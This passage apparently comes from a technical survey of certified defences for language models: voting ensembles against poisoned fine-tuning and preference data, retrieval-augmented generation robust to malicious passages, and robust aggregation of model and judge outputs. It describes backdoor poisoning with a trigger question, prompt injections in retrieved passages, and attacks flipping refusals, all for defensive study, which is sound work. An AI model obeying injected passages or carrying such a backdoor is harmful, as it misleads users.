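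For validity, the defender gives every model the prompt and the beginning of the harmful phrase, then counts the votes for the phrase's next token. Ghitu and Wicker again take the smallest radius along the phrase. This is stricter than necessary for keeping the complete phrase from opening an answer, because the attacker would need every token to win its vote with the same poisoned data. Suppose the votes on the words of "mix bleach with ammonia" withstand 8, 6, 0 and 4 corrupted models. The zero means only that the models would write "with" once they had written "mix bleach". An attacker with eight corrupted models still can't produce the first word, and so can't produce the phrase. These numbers don't apply if the phrase follows a friendly introduction, because the context is then different.

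Token-by-token voting is slow because no model can start on the next token until all of them have voted on the current one. With 500 models, a 100-token answer takes 50,000 predictions in 100 sequential rounds.

As an alternative, Ghitu and Wicker let each model write a phrase of several tokens by itself and then vote on the phrases. The same proofs apply to phrases as to tokens, but models that give equivalent answers in different words may split their votes. Suppose 18 of 20 models refuse a dangerous request, nine with "I'm sorry, but I can't" and nine with "Sorry, I can't do that", while two write the harmful phrase. One corrupted model can change which refusal wins, so the answer isn't stable against any corruption. It is still valid against five corrupted models if the harmful phrase loses ties, because an attacker has to give that phrase more votes than each refusal. Comparing the harmful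 phrase with one refusal at a time would certify validity against only three.

In tests with phrases of five tokens, the validity guarantees were similar to those for single tokens and took about a fifth of the computation. Later phrases were often more stable than earlier ones. Ghitu and Wicker found that the models tended to give the same stock refusal, especially when each shard had less data. Some of the measured stability therefore comes from these refusals.

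The stability tests did not save computation, because Ghitu and Wicker had each model generate its answer only once and stored the results. If they took the later phrases from these stored answers, each phrase continues its own model's earlier words instead of the phrase that won the vote. The certificates would still hold, but the winning phrases might not fit together.

For conversations, Ghitu and Wicker count an attack as successful only if the harmful output survives every turn. For example, advice to mix bleach with ammonia must still be in the model's output after the user asks "Are you sure?" This is harder for the attacker, who has to make one poisoned data set work on several prompts, so a collective certificate like that of Chen and colleagues can give a stronger guarantee. But the guarantee does not rule out a harmful first answer, which a user may act on without asking again.

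### Certifying tool calls

Ghitu and Wicker first tested the method on a model that calls software tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard interface between models and tools. They split 50,000 examples involving 150 tools into 500 shards of 100, and fine-tuned a separate copy of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, on each shard. They used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the pretrained weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones.

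The vote picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. The median radius was 249, or 0.5% of the training examples, which is about the maximum for a vote among 500 models.

This result hardly tests the advantage of validity over stability. The harmful set contained every other valid tool call, so the attacker could aim for whichever was easiest to reach, which is nearly the same as changing the answer in any way. The median radius also measures how hard the answers are to change, whether or not they are right. About a third of the calls went to the wrong tool, and many of those may have large radii too. The accuracy figure covers only the choice of tool, not whether the model filled in the right amount or account number.

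Running 500 models one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Running them all at once would cut the time to 0.3 seconds but would require 500 times as much hardware. Ghitu and Wicker also tried fine-tuning only the last three layers, so that the models could share the computation in the first 13. This was almost six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median radius to 163.

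### Certifying preference training

The second set of experiments used preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers with one marked as better. Ghitu and Wicker split Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless answers into 20 shards and used them to train three kinds of model with one billion to four billion parameters. They looked most closely at the first token, because many attacks succeed by changing "Sorry" to "Sure".

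In the validity test, the target for each prompt was a helpful but unsafe answer from the data set. The table gives the share of prompts whose first token was certified, without run-offs or collective certificates, against different numbers of changes to the training data.

| Model | Guarantee | 1 change | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Stability | 94.6% | 83.2% | 70.2% | 58.5% | 45.5% |
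| OLMo-1B | Validity | 100% | 100% | 99.1% | 82.6% | 54.8% |
| Gemma2-2B | Stability | 86.3% | 66.2% | 45.2% | 26.8% | 9.6% |
| Gemma2-2B | Validity | 100% | 100% | 98.5% | 65.6% | 26.2% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | Stability | 91.8% | 79.7% | 67.4% | 50.2% | 22.5% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | Validity | 100% | 99.0% | 95.6% | 72.6% | 38.6% |

A vote among 20 models can withstand at most nine corrupted models. To certify stability at this level, all 20 must choose the same first token, or 19 if that token also wins ties. OLMo's models met this condition on almost half of the prompts and Gemma's on about a tenth. Validity is also hard to certify at this level, because nine corrupted models give the target nine votes and another token must then get nine or ten of the remaining eleven, depending on which token wins ties.

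Validity certifies many more prompts than stability at five changes, but the comparison is not quite fair because Ghitu and Wicker sampled the tokens at a temperature of 0.15 for validity and 0.25 for stability. A lower temperature makes each choice of token less random, so the models agree more.

The perfect scores for validity are also surprising. Safe and unsafe answers can easily begin with the same word, such as "I", and if the models already choose that word, the target wins without an attack. A score of 100% means this never happened on the test prompts. Ghitu and Wicker may have left such prompts out, or they may have used the formula as printed, which would count these prompts as highly robust.

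The guarantees become much weaker over longer stretches of text. The certified stable part of an answer averaged about six tokens against one change and half a token or less against nine. The run-off of Rezaei and colleagues raised the one-change average to about eight tokens, the figure given in the paper's abstract. It also raised first-token stability by up to 46 points, far more than it had added on images. Language models may benefit more because they often split their votes among several acceptable words, but Ghitu and Wicker do not explain the difference.

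For validity, they measured how far into the unsafe answer the next unsafe token stayed certified. The average was 20 to 25 tokens against one change and 8 to 9 tokens against nine changes.

With the collective certificate, Ghitu and Wicker report first-token validity of 93% to 99% and an average length of at least 21 tokens, even against nine changes. These figures need checking because the program they print lets the attacker corrupt only models that already vote for the target, while their text describes the opposite. The program also finds the largest share of prompts that an attack could change, but the theorem treats this as the share that stays safe. The results also look odd. At nine changes, the collective certificate raised first-token validity by 44 to 69 points, but first-token stability rose by less than one point for one model and fell slightly for the other two. The tests also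 grouped 100 separate prompts instead of following conversations.

Ghitu and Wicker also conclude that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, is much more secure than preference training. Their experiments cannot isolate the effect of the training method, because the tool-calling test used 500 shards and 150 tools, while the preference test used 20 shards and open-ended text.

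### Measured attacks

The certificate covers at most nine changes, which is very few compared with the 16,000 to 20,000 pairs, counting repeats, used to train each of the 20 models. Ghitu and Wicker therefore also tested an attack far beyond the certified limit, poisoning about 10% of the preference data. They changed the preferred answers to mention immigration, Trump, Starbucks or Tesla, and used the question "What do you think?" as a trigger.

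The attack's success was the increase in how often the model mentioned the subject after the trigger, compared with a model trained on clean data. The vote reduced this increase in all 24 combinations of model, subject and temperature. The largest increase for a single model was 48.9 percentage points, for mentions of Tesla by OLMo at a temperature of 0.8. The vote reduced that to 5.7 points, which was the largest increase for any ensemble.

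No certificate covers this result, because poisoning a tenth of the data at random almost certainly reaches every shard. Voting may not be the only reason for the improvement. Ghitu and Wicker kept the total amount of training equal, so the single model trained for 5,000 steps and each member of the ensemble for 250, which gave each member much less time to learn the backdoor. They do not report how one of these members performs alone, which would show how much the vote adds, or how helpful the ensemble's answers were on ordinary questions.

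### What the certificates take for granted

All the models start from the same pretrained model, and the certificates cover only the fine-tuning data. If someone poisoned the pretraining data, as in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, every copy would carry the same backdoor and the models could all vote for the attacker's output. Pretraining a separate model on each shard would remove this weakness, but it would take far more computation and leave each model with much less text to learn from.

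Starting from the same model also helps the copies agree. The median radius for tool calls was almost the highest possible, whereas Levine and Feizi's image classifiers, trained from scratch, fell well short of their limit. Without any fine-tuning, 500 identical copies would always agree when run without randomness, and no change to the fine-tuning data could affect them. But they would be right only 40% of the time, so a large radius means little without good accuracy. The shared start doesn't fully explain the agreement, though, since the models with only three fine-tuned layers had more in common but agreed less.

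A further problem is that random sampling breaks the proof, because at any temperature above zero a model trained on clean data can choose a different token on a second run. A defender therefore has to fix the seeds for sampling as well as for training, calculating each model's sampling seed from the prompt and the text so far. The certificate then covers the answer produced with those seeds. Ghitu and Wicker do not mention fixed seeds for sampling.

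The paper also doesn't specify how examples are assigned to shards, which affects what the 249 changes can be. If the assignment uses a hash of each example's content, as in Deep Partition Aggregation, the certificate covers 249 insertions and deletions but only 124 replacements. If it uses each example's position in a list, the certificate covers 249 replacements but may not cover even one deletion. The paper's formal definition uses symmetric difference, which fits the hash, but it describes the result in terms of an attacker who must poison at least 249 examples.

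### Earlier work and a rival approach

Partitioning and voting had already produced certificates for sequences of choices, though not for text. *COPA* (2022) certifies agents that learn from recorded episodes, such as past games. It uses a hash to assign each whole episode to a shard, trains one policy on each shard, and has the policies vote on every action. Each action influences the next state, just as each token influences the next context. *COPA* also calculates a separate certificate for each step.

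*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, which Wicker co-wrote, gave formal guarantees against targeted poisoning by bounding the training of a single model. Ghitu and Wicker's later statement that, to their knowledge, no earlier work gave formal guarantees against targeted attacks is therefore too broad. The guarantees for generated text do appear to be new.

These guarantees could probably be stronger, because one bad example among 100 may not be enough to control a model's vote. Mohgaonkar and colleagues showed how much a defender can gain by calculating each model's own robustness, but their method covers only flipped labels. In tool calling and preference training, an attacker can also rewrite the text of the examples.

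Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) object in *Defense via Consensus* that a limit on the number of poisoned examples misses an important threat. A laboratory may buy training data from several suppliers, and a dishonest supplier can corrupt every example it delivers. If a hash spreads those examples over all the shards, they affect every model.

They propose training a separate model, called a teacher, on each supplier's data. To combine the teachers, the defender takes the lowest probability that any of them gives to each possible next token, then rescales these numbers so that they add up to 1. Suppose one teacher gives "Eagle" a probability of 70%, "The" 20% and "A" 10%, while another gives them 2%, 58% and 40%. Averaging would give "Eagle" 36%, but the minimum rule gives it about 6% because only one teacher favours it. A second version of the rule starts from the pretrained model's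 probabilities and changes a token's probability only if all the teachers moved it in the same direction.

The teachers then write new answers to the training prompts by this rule, and a fresh copy of the pretrained model learns from them. Users run only this one model, which avoids the delay of running a large ensemble. Narang and colleagues tested the method on visible planted phrases, on a preference for pandas or eagles hidden in sequences of numbers, and on bad medical advice mixed into training data for another task. They report that it suppressed the unwanted behaviour and kept the skills common to the suppliers' data.

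The method assumes that more suppliers teach the useful skill than teach any one unwanted behaviour. It has been tested in experiments but has no certificate. Training a single model on a certified ensemble's answers would not easily provide one either, because the new model would be guaranteed to stay the same only if none of its training answers could change. Among thousands of answers, some are likely to have a certified radius of zero.

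A defender who wants a certificate against dishonest suppliers could instead give each supplier its own shard and keep the vote. The same proof applies, since it allows any amount of bad data within a shard. In the example with 20 models, the certificate would hold against four dishonest suppliers out of 20, however many examples they poisoned. It would be difficult to find 20 suppliers who independently collect data for the same task.

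## Can an answer be certified when some retrieved documents are malicious?

A defender can certify an answer if the model reads the retrieved documents separately and enough of the benign ones contain the answer. So far this works best for short factual answers with one malicious document among ten.

In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches a collection for passages related to the user's question and puts the best matches into the language model's prompt. Search engines that answer in prose work this way. Certificates against poisoned training data require the defender to train models, but here the corrupted inputs are passages that the model reads when it answers, so the defender does not have to train any.

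When all the passages share one prompt, each can influence every word of the answer. A malicious passage may contain a false claim or a prompt injection, which is an instruction to ignore everything else and give the attacker's answer. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) put one passage with such an instruction among ten. Llama 2, a small open model, then gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions they took from RealtimeQA, a dataset about current events.

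### Reading each passage alone

RobustRAG splits the retrieved passages into groups, has the model answer the question from each group separately, and combines the answers. By default, each passage is its own group, so one malicious passage among ten can corrupt only one of the ten answers. In the same way, one poisoned training example can corrupt only one model when models trained on separate shards of the data vote.

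For multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG gives each retrieved passage one vote. A malicious passage that enters the top ten pushes out the lowest-ranked passage. If one option leads by more than one vote among the remaining nine, the malicious passage's vote cannot change the winner. It narrows the lead by only one, rather than two as in Deep Partition Aggregation, because the count already excludes the displaced passage's vote.

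Voting works badly when the model can phrase its answer freely, because "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" would count as different answers. Xiang and colleagues offer two ways to combine freely phrased answers.

### Counting keywords

The first way has four steps:

1. Ask the model to answer from each passage alone, or to reply "I don't know" if the passage does not help. Discard the replies of "I don't know".
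2. Extract the informative words and phrases from each remaining answer, and count each of them once per answer.
3. Keep the keywords whose count reaches a threshold. The threshold is αn or β, whichever is smaller, where n is the number of remaining answers.
4. Give the model the question and the surviving keywords in alphabetical order, without any passages, and return its answer.

Each keyword counts once per answer, so an attacker gains nothing by repeating a word. For short answers, α is 0.2 and β is 3, so the threshold is 2 when all ten passages produce an answer.

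Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, and an attacker's passage has displaced one of the ten honest passages that would have been retrieved. Of the nine that remain, seven lead the model to answer "Canberra", one "Sydney" and one "Melbourne". The malicious passage can make the model produce any words.

| Keyword | Count from honest passages | Count with the malicious passage | Does it reach the threshold of 2? |
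|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 7 | 7 or 8 | Always |
| Sydney | 1 | 1 or 2 | If the attacker chooses |
| Melbourne | 1 | 1 or 2 | If the attacker chooses |
| Perth, or any other word | 0 | 0 or 1 | Never |

The attacker can write infinitely many passages, but these can produce only four keyword lists: Canberra alone, Canberra with Sydney, Canberra with Melbourne, and all three. The defender runs the last step on each list. If the model answers correctly every time, no single injected passage can make the answer wrong. The attacker could also make the malicious passage produce "I don't know", which lowers the threshold to 1.8, but a keyword must still appear in two answers to reach it.

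Each additional keyword the attacker controls doubles the number of lists. When there are more than 15 such keywords, Xiang and colleagues treat the answer as uncertified. They count an answer as correct if it contains the reference answer, so a certified answer may also mention Sydney.

The example depends on the threshold being higher than the number of malicious passages. If only four honest passages produce an answer, the malicious one brings the total to five, the threshold falls to 1, and "Perth" meets it. The certification procedure in Xiang and colleagues' paper misses this case because it considers only keywords that occur in the honest answers, though their code may check for it.

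### Adding up probabilities

The second way combines the model's predictions as it generates the answer. At each step, the model predicts the next token from each passage separately, and the defender adds up each token's probabilities across the passages. If the highest total exceeds the second highest by more than a margin η, the token with the highest total is added to the answer. Otherwise, the model predicts the next token without using any passage.

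Unlike the numbers in an ordinary mean, a probability can't be larger than 1, so one malicious passage can change the lead by at most 1. With η = 4 and one malicious passage, there are three cases:

| Lead among the honest passages | Next token |
|---|---|
| More than 5 | Always the leading token |
| More than 3 and up to 5 | Either the leading token or the model's own choice, as the attacker prefers |
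| Up to 3 | Always the model's own choice |

In the middle case, the certification procedure continues from both possibilities, which produces a tree of possible answers. The certificate is the score of the worst answer in the tree. For short answers, Xiang and colleagues set η to 0, because the model rarely answers correctly without passages. The attacker can then choose any token when the lead is 1 or less, and the certification fails.

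The tree can contain more than a thousand answers. In some tests on longer texts, Xiang and colleagues scored a random sample of 100 of them, so those results are estimates rather than strict lower limits.

### What the tests found

Xiang and colleagues tested three models on 100 short questions from each of two sets, RealtimeQA and Natural Questions, and on writing 50 biographies. They used the top ten passages from Google Search for each task. The table shows some results with one injected passage. Another language model scored the biographies from 0 to 100.

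| Task | Model and method | Ordinary system, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | GPT-3.5, vote | 80.4% | 76.4% | 69.6% |
| RealtimeQA, short answers | Mistral 7B, keywords | 69% | 71% | 38% |
| Natural Questions | Llama 2, probabilities | 57% | 53% | 36% |
| Biographies | Mistral 7B, probabilities with η = 4 | 78.4 | 63.4 | 51.2 |

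The ordinary system has no certified accuracy. With only 100 questions, sampling error alone could move the 38% figure by about ten points in either direction.

RobustRAG did much better against actual attacks than its certificates guarantee. On RealtimeQA, Mistral with the keyword method answered 72% of the questions correctly under prompt injection, compared with a certified 38%. Either the certified figure is too low or a stronger attack exists. Llama 2 gave the attacker's answer 12% of the time with the keyword method and 5% with the probability method, down from 97% without the defence. Over all the tests, the defence reduced attack success from 90% or more in the worst cases to around 10%.

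An attacker who can rewrite a passage does more damage than one who can only add a passage, because rewriting can remove the most useful passage, while adding displaces only the lowest-ranked one. Against one rewritten passage, certified accuracy on RealtimeQA fell from 38% to 28% with keywords and from 37% to 23% with probabilities.

Reading the passages separately took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as reading them together, rather than ten times as long, because each prompt is much shorter.

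To compute the certificate, the defender needs the honest passages and the correct answer, and a deployed system has neither. Certified accuracy therefore measures how well the defence works on test questions, and a user does not receive a certificate with each answer.

### Honest passages must outnumber malicious ones

The number of malicious passages that RobustRAG can tolerate depends on how many honest passages contain the answer. Xiang and colleagues point out that if there are at least as many malicious passages as honest ones containing the answer, even a person could not work out the right answer from the passages alone. For example, if two of ten passages are malicious and only two of the honest ones contain the answer, the other six do not help, and the malicious answer has as much support as the true one.

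The limit on malicious passages resembles the breakdown point of the median, but irrelevant honest passages do not count towards the majority. RobustRAG still had a certified accuracy above 50% on multiple-choice questions when three of the ten passages were malicious, but its certified accuracy on short answers fell to zero when five were.

The limit applies to the passages the search returns, not to the whole collection, so five planted pages can defeat the guarantee if they all reach the top ten. Xiang and colleagues argue that this is unlikely in web search because an attacker would have to get several sites past the search engine's defences. The argument is weaker for a collection that anyone can edit.

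Reading each passage separately also prevents the model from combining facts from different passages. Suppose a user asks where the director of a film was born. One passage names the director and another gives that person's birthplace. The model should reply "I don't know" when given either passage alone, and RobustRAG then discards both replies.

Larger groups help a little, since the model reads the passages in a group together. With three passages per group and no attack, the probability method's accuracy with Mistral on RealtimeQA rose by seven points, matching the ordinary system. But ten passages make only four groups, so one malicious passage corrupts a quarter of the answers and certified accuracy falls. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting a complex question into simple ones and answering each in turn. The second question would then depend on the answer to the first, so certifying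 the second answer would be of little use unless the first were certified too.

### Choosing documents that agree

Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, use the separate answers only to decide which passages to trust, and then let the model read those passages together. Their method works as follows:

1. Have the model answer the question from each passage alone, and drop the passages that lead to "I don't know".
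2. Compare every pair of answers with a second model, which is trained to detect contradictions.
3. Find the largest set of passages whose answers do not contradict each other. If several sets are equally large, prefer the one with the higher-ranked passages.
4. Give the model the question and all the passages in that set.

If passages 1 and 3 support one answer and passages 2 and 4 support another, the method keeps 1 and 3. Finding the largest set takes exponential time in general, but 20 passages have only about a million subsets, which a computer can check in milliseconds.

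Shen and colleagues compared this method with RobustRAG's keyword method using ten passages, one of which contained a prompt injection. The table gives the results for GPT-4o-mini.

| Task and method | No attack | Malicious passage ranked first | Malicious passage ranked tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, ordinary system | 77% | 49% | 64% |
| RealtimeQA, RobustRAG | 71% | 68% | 70% |
| RealtimeQA, ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 76% |
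| Biographies, ordinary system | 81 | 66 | 10 |
| Biographies, RobustRAG | 61 | 60 | 61 |
| Biographies, ReliabilityRAG | 80 | 78 | 79 |

ReliabilityRAG helps most with biographies, where a list of keywords loses much of what the passages contain. But it does not solve the film director problem, because the first step would drop both passages.

The guarantee is weaker than RobustRAG's because it covers which passages the model receives, not what it answers. It also depends on the accuracy of the contradiction detector. If the detector never errs and fewer than half of the passages are malicious, the method selects exactly the honest ones. For an imperfect detector, Shen and colleagues prove that the chance of selecting any malicious passage shrinks exponentially as the number of passages grows, provided that at most a fifth of them are malicious and the detector is accurate enough.

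The theorem requires a highly accurate detector. With m honest passages, the chance that the detector flags a contradiction between two honest answers must be below 1/(2m). That is about 6% for eight honest passages and 0.6% for 80, so the detector has to improve as the number of passages grows, and the theorem holds only when that number is large. The detector used in the experiments is 91% accurate on a standard test and 70% on one designed to be difficult. These tests have three possible labels, so the scores don't translate directly into the theorem's error rates, but they give little reason to think that the conditions hold.

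The theorem also assumes that a malicious passage usually leads to an answer that contradicts the honest ones. An attacker might violate this assumption with a passage that leads to the right answer when the model reads it alone, but contains an instruction that takes effect only when other passages are present. Such a passage would pass the contradiction test and then enter the shared prompt. RobustRAG with one passage per group prevents this because the passages never share a prompt.

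### Whether to trust the ranking

Xiang and colleagues assume that an attacker can put a malicious passage at any rank, so they do not use the ranking as evidence. Shen and colleagues argue that the top ranks are the hardest to corrupt because search engines have spent more than two decades fighting manipulation.

They rely on the ranking even more when there are 50 passages. That is too many to check every subset, so the system draws 20 random pairs of passages, answers from each pair, and looks for the largest set of pairs whose answers agree. Each passage is 10% less likely to be drawn than the one ranked just above it, so the top passage appears in about four of the 20 pairs on average, while the lowest is unlikely to appear in any.

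With Mistral on RealtimeQA, this method reached 72% accuracy both without an attack and with a malicious passage at rank 50, but only 54% with one at rank 1. Shen and colleagues also report that it withstands corruption of up to 40% of the passages much better than RobustRAG does, but the attacker in that test corrupted the lowest-ranked passages. With these weights, the bottom 20 of 50 passages make up less than 4% of the draws, so the test shows little about an attacker who can get a passage ranked at the top.

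### A bound on a vector

Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, look for agreement among the passages without having the model answer from each of them. They represent each passage by an embedding, a vector that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings have vectors in similar directions. With eight passages, the method has four steps:

1. Form all 56 possible groups of three passages, and join the three embeddings in each group into one long vector.
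2. For each group, find the smallest angle within which more than half of all the groups lie.
3. Choose the group for which this angle is smallest.
4. Average the three embeddings in that group, with more weight on passages similar to the question, and give the model this average in place of the text.

One malicious passage appears in 21 of the 56 groups, which leaves a majority of 35 clean ones. Two malicious passages would leave only 20 clean groups, so the method tolerates one malicious passage in eight. The eight-passage experiments described as having 20% poisoning contain only one malicious passage, or 12.5%, because Tan and colleagues round 1.6 down to one.

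When there are many passages, groups of n tolerate a malicious share of up to 1 − 2^(−1/n), the same formula as for random groups in bagging. The limit is about 21% for groups of three and 13% for groups of five. Some of the experiments include too many malicious passages for the guarantee to apply. With four among 20, only 560 of the 1,140 groups of three are clean, which is less than half.

Tan and colleagues prove an upper bound on the angle by which an attack within the limit can turn the chosen group's vector. In their main test on Natural Questions, against planted false claims, the bound averaged about 70° for Mistral and 100° for Vicuna, another open model. Two vectors at 90° have a cosine similarity of zero, so these bounds allow the attacker to replace most of the original meaning.

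Even a much smaller angle would not certify the answer, because no theorem in the paper limits how much a language model's answer can change when its input vector turns slightly. The bound also applies to the long joined vector, but the model receives the average of that vector's three parts. RobustRAG's certificate, by contrast, covers the text the user sees.

The bound on the angle holds even if malicious passages resemble honest ones. But to guarantee that the chosen group contains no malicious passages, Tan and colleagues have to assume that most clean groups lie close together and that every group with a malicious passage lies farther away. An attacker can try to break this assumption by writing passages that closely resemble honest ones.

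In practice, the method blocked most attacks. The table compares its results with RobustRAG's keyword method when one of eight passages contained a false claim. HotpotQA is a set of questions that require facts from several passages.

| Model and data set | RobustRAG, accuracy | RobustRAG, attack success | PRA-RAG, accuracy | PRA-RAG, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, Natural Questions | 66% | 9% | 62% | 1% |
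| Mistral, HotpotQA | 56% | 24% | 37% | 3% |
| Vicuna, Natural Questions | 40% | 8% | 49% | 1% |
| Vicuna, HotpotQA | 31% | 10% | 49% | 0% |

In every case, fewer attacks succeeded against PRA-RAG, but with Mistral it also gave fewer correct answers. It took about 6 seconds per question, compared with 27 for RobustRAG.

The same tests give mixed evidence on how much accuracy RobustRAG loses by reading each passage separately. Without an attack, its accuracy on HotpotQA was 57% with Mistral, slightly above the ordinary system's 55%. With Vicuna, it was 44%, compared with 55% for the ordinary system. Mistral may have answered some questions from its training or from a single passage.

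### Newer attacks and defences

Some newer attacks need only one passage. Tan and colleagues describe one that labels the correct answer as outdated and offers a false update, and another that makes the system refuse to answer. RobustRAG's proof covers both, because it allows the malicious passage to contain anything. In Tan and colleagues' main tests of PRA-RAG, these two attacks and two others each succeeded at most 9% of the time. However, they used the attacks with their default settings, and none was designed to evade PRA-RAG. Outlier removal also seemed to protect training data until researchers designed attacks to evade it.

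More recent defences also try to stop malicious passages before they reach the model. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) presents two defences for the retrieval stage. Xiang and colleagues recommend reducing the number of malicious passages at this stage, before RobustRAG combines the rest. *RAGSentinel* (2026) uses a geometric consensus to select a trusted set of passages, and the model writes its answer from those.

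## Can medians and trimmed means be applied to the outputs of language models?

A system can apply medians and trimmed means to language model outputs that are numbers, such as scores, probabilities and embeddings. This helps when a minority of the models are corrupted, but not when most of them make the same mistake without being corrupted.

The corrupted inputs here are mostly whole models. Suppose a company sends each question to five models from different suppliers and combines their answers. An attacker may control one of the models, or one may malfunction.

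How the company can combine the answers depends on what the models return. If they return scores from 0 to 4, it can take the median. If every model gives probabilities for the same list of answers, the company can combine them one answer at a time. This also works for next-token probabilities if the models share a vocabulary. Sentences have no median, because nothing lies halfway between "take ibuprofen" and "see a doctor". The company could average the sentences' embeddings, but the result would be a vector, so it would still have to pick one of the original sentences, such as the one whose embedding is closest to the average.

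### Trimming probabilities

*Robust Federated Inference* (Dhasade, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2025) studies a server that sends each input to n models with different owners and gets back a probability for every class. Normally, the server averages these probabilities and returns the class with the highest average. But up to f of the models, where f is less than half of n, may return any probabilities, and these models may differ from one input to the next. The server therefore takes a trimmed mean of each class's probabilities, dropping the f highest and f lowest.

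Suppose five models classify a news article as sport, business or politics.

| Model | Sport | Business | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| D | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| E | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

If an attacker makes model A return a probability of 1 for business, the averages become 0.39 for sport and 0.44 for business, so the server picks business. With f = 1, the trimmed mean drops A's 0 and B's 0.52 for sport, and A's 1 and B's 0.27 for business. The remaining values average 0.48 for sport and 0.32 for business, so the server still picks sport.

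A trimmed mean close to the honest average can still give a different answer. If the honest averages are 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, then an estimate of 0.49, 0.50 and 0.01 is very close but puts another class first. The guarantee therefore depends on the margin, which is the gap between the top two classes in the average of all n uncorrupted outputs. Dhasade and colleagues prove that the trimmed mean picks the same class as that average if

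margin > 2 × (√(κn/(n − f)) + √(f/(n − f))) × σ,

where κ = 6f/(n − 2f) × (1 + f/(n − 2f)).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the uncorrupted models' probabilities for the class on which they disagree most. As in distributed training, κ is an upper bound on the trimmed mean's robustness coefficient.

The first square root bounds the distance between the trimmed mean and the average of the n − f honest outputs. The second bounds the distance between that average and the average of the outputs all n models would have returned without an attack. If the total error for every class is less than half the margin, the top class does not change.

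For five models with one corrupted, the right-hand side is 4.65σ. In the example, σ is 0.028, so the margin must exceed 0.13. The margin is 0.20, so no single corrupted model can change the answer. The factor multiplying σ grows with the corrupted share f/n. With 17 models, it is 1.8 if one is corrupted and 5.6 if four are.

The condition can be much stricter than necessary. Suppose four models give sport a probability of 1 and the fifth gives business a probability of 1. The margin is 0.6 and σ is 0.4, so the theorem requires a margin above 1.86, which is impossible. Yet corrupting one model can at worst change the split from four-to-one to three-to-two, and the trimmed mean would still be higher for sport, at 0.67 against 0.33 for business.

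The condition also uses the uncorrupted outputs, which a server under attack cannot see.

### How well trimming probabilities works

Dhasade and colleagues tested 17 models, four of them corrupted, on two sets of photographs and on AG-News, a set of news articles to sort by topic. For AG-News, the only language task, they used DistilBERT, a small language model, which classified the articles but did not generate text. The table shows the lowest accuracy across six attacks.

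| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | AG-News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 24.6% | 39.3% | 54.9% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 27.8% | 41.7% | 53.2% |
| Geometric median | 25.4% | 39.0% | 52.6% |
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | 27.2% | 44.9% | 55.3% |
| DeepSet-TM | 48.2% | 49.6% | 77.5% |

The trimmed mean was hardly better than the average on news articles. One likely reason is that probabilities cannot exceed 1, so a few false ones cannot shift an average far and trimming has less to correct. Each model also learned from a different mix of classes, which makes the outputs of honest models differ more.

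DeepSet-TM, the paper's own method, trains a small neural network to combine the probabilities, using examples with simulated corruption. In use, the network takes a trimmed mean where it would otherwise take an ordinary mean.

DeepSet-TM's lead of 22 percentage points on AG-News comes mostly from one attack, of the kind its training simulated. Without that attack, its lowest accuracy is still 77.5%, but the lowest accuracy of the coordinate-wise median, the best of the simpler rules, rises to 74.1%.

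### Panels of judges

Developers often use language models as judges to score the answers of other language models, and some average the scores of several judges. *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) replaces the average with the geometric median. Each judge gives a vector of scores, such as one for correctness and one for verbosity, and the geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to these vectors.

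As in the wall example, one failing judge can shift the average by any amount only if it can give scores outside the scale. If the system rejects such scores, one of three judges on a scale from 0 to 4 can shift the average by at most 1.33.

The experiments used 13 open-weight judges with 4 billion to 675 billion parameters. Acharya and colleagues formed four panels of three judges, with 21 billion to 89 billion parameters per panel, and replaced each judge's scores with false ones at a fixed rate of up to 50%. The errors in the table are root mean squared errors relative to reference scores. The last two rows are for HelpSteer 2, where people rated answers from 0 to 4 on five attributes.

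| False scores | Average compared with geometric median |
|---|---|
| Zero for every attribute | Errors differ by at most 0.3 |
| The true scores reversed, so 4 becomes 0 | Errors differ by at most 0.3 |
| The lowest or highest score at random for each attribute | 1.45 and 1.18 when 30% of scores are false |
| Extreme values outside the scale | About 4,951 and 9.2 when 40% of scores are false |

In the last row, the geometric median's error of 9.2 is too large to be useful on a scale from 0 to 4, even though it compares well with the other methods. A judge that gave every answer a 2 would do far better. With three judges and a failure rate of 40%, at least two fail on 35% of the answers, and the geometric median cannot tolerate two failures out of three. Rejecting scores outside the scale would have removed most of the false ones.

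The random extremes are a better test because they stay within the scale. With 30% of scores false, a panel with 38 billion parameters in total had an error of 1.18, compared with 1.55 for a single judge with 675 billion. But a single judge has no other scores to offset its false ones. Comparing the geometric median with the average on the same panel is a fairer measure of what robust aggregation adds, and there the geometric median reduced the error by about 19%.

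The coordinate-wise median did about as well as the geometric median against three of the four corruption types, but worse against random extremes. Acharya and colleagues argue that the coordinate-wise median cannot detect a vector whose scores are plausible individually but not in combination.

But the coordinate-wise median may not need to detect such a vector. Suppose the true scores for two attributes are (2.5, 2.5) on a scale from 0 to 5. Three honest judges give (2.4, 2.6), (2.5, 2.4) and (2.6, 2.5), and a failing judge gives (0, 5). The average is 0.88 from the true scores, the geometric median 0.14 and the coordinate-wise median 0.07. The geometric median's advantage in the experiments may come from answers on which two or three judges failed at once. At a failure rate of 30%, this happens on 22% of answers.

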